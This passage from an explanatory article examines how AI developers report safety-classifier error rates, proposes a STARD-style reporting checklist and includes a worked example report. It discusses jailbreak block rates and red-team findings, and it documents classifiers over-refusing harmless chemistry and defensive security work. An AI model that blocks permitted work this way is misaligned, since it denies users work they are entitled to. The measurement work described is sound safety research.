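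Exam questions are a harsh test, but outsiders with access can run the same fixed set again after the next update, which is often not possible with a company's own percentages. The results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. The same flag produced a refusal through the developer interface and a fallback to a weaker model in Anthropic's apps. In Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it would have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's answers.

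Anthropic's later models still reroute such questions. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November 2026 model, warns that "many queries" on biology and cybersecurity will go to less capable models.

### Reporting one error without the other

Companies often publish a figure for one kind of error and only describe the other. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity classifier blocked the technique found by Amazon in over 99% of cases. It also said that harmless coding requests would trigger the classifier more often, but gave no figure. In August, it reported the 85% reduction in fallbacks but only described the remaining protection. A company can achieve either result by moving the threshold, which makes the other kind of error more common.

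OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 safeguards have a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges the safeguards catch, so these figures don't show how many harmless users are interrupted. In the running example, if scores are normally distributed, a recall of 94.8% comes with about 88,000 false alarms a day when the means for harmful and harmless exchanges are 4 standard deviations apart, and about 3,700 when they are 5 standard deviations apart.

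Developers of open guard models, such as Iris Content Guard, more often report both false positive and false negative rates, but they measure them on test sets. They don't see the traffic of the operators who run their models, so each operator has to measure the flag rate again on its own traffic.

Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons results come closest to a complete report. For the same classifiers, they give the share of synthetic jailbreak attempts blocked (about 95%), the rise in refusals on general traffic, and error rates on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates and the number of vulnerabilities per red-team query. The vulnerability rate is useful for comparing systems, but it isn't a true positive rate. To exclude people who weren't really attacking the system, the researchers also counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries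 refused.

The Fable 5.1 system card has a better-designed test of false positives. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, and measured how many of those sessions each classifier would block. This estimates the false positive rate on real requests in the field where people are complaining. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer defensive sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The card's text gives no percentages for this result.

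The comparison with Sonnet 5 also shows why a report should include both false positives and missed harmful requests. Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked defensive work less often, but they missed some of the prohibited requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on another set of harmful cybersecurity requests. That is reassuring about those requests, but a perfect score can't show how close the classifiers are to failing.

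For the card's test of vulnerability searches, Anthropic drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If those probes resemble the one in the safeguards, the sample contains too many requests that the safeguards would flag, and the measured block rate on defensive work is too high. A language model labeled the examples in both tests, and it could have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

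### What a usable report would state

Medical journals have had a common standard for such reports since 2003, a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). Under its 2015 revision, which has 30 items, researchers should report how they selected participants, whether they fixed the test's cut-off in advance, and whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result. They should also include confidence intervals and a table of test results against true diagnoses.

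Most of this carries over to output classifiers. A usable report would state:

1. The unit of counting, the products covered and the dates, and whether the classifier was blocking users or running in a shadow deployment.
2. What counts as harmful, and how the company counts dual-use requests and harmless ones in the safety margin.
3. How the company chose the threshold, and whether it did so before seeing the test data.
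4. The number of exchanges behind each rate, who judged which were harmful, and whether they knew the classifier's verdict.
5. Both error rates at the same threshold, with confidence intervals.
6. Separate false positive rates for the fields most affected, such as chemistry and computer security.
7. For any claimed improvement, both error rates before and after, measured on the same traffic under the same rules.

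Some of these figures probably exist already, because Anthropic charges for certain refused requests only in categories where it measures few false positives.

STARD's table is the hardest part to copy, because a company would have to estimate how many harmful exchanges it missed and publish the uncertainty. In the running example, with an invented margin of error for the misses, the core of a report could be:

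> On one day, the classifier flagged 5,090 of 10 million exchanges across all products. Reviewers who did not know which exchanges it had flagged judged 90 of the 5,090 harmful. We estimate from a sample weighted by score that it missed 10 more harmful exchanges (95% interval 3 to 40), which gives a true positive rate of 90% (69% to 97%). It flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges overall and 26% of those about advanced chemistry.

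Companies have a reason to withhold some details, since attackers read these reports. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method to protect the system. Attackers could use a list of detection rates by type of attack to choose which type to try, so a company might show it only to outside testers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change. An overall false positive rate, or one for all of chemistry, is almost useless to an attacker, and a chemist could use it to decide whether to pay for the product.
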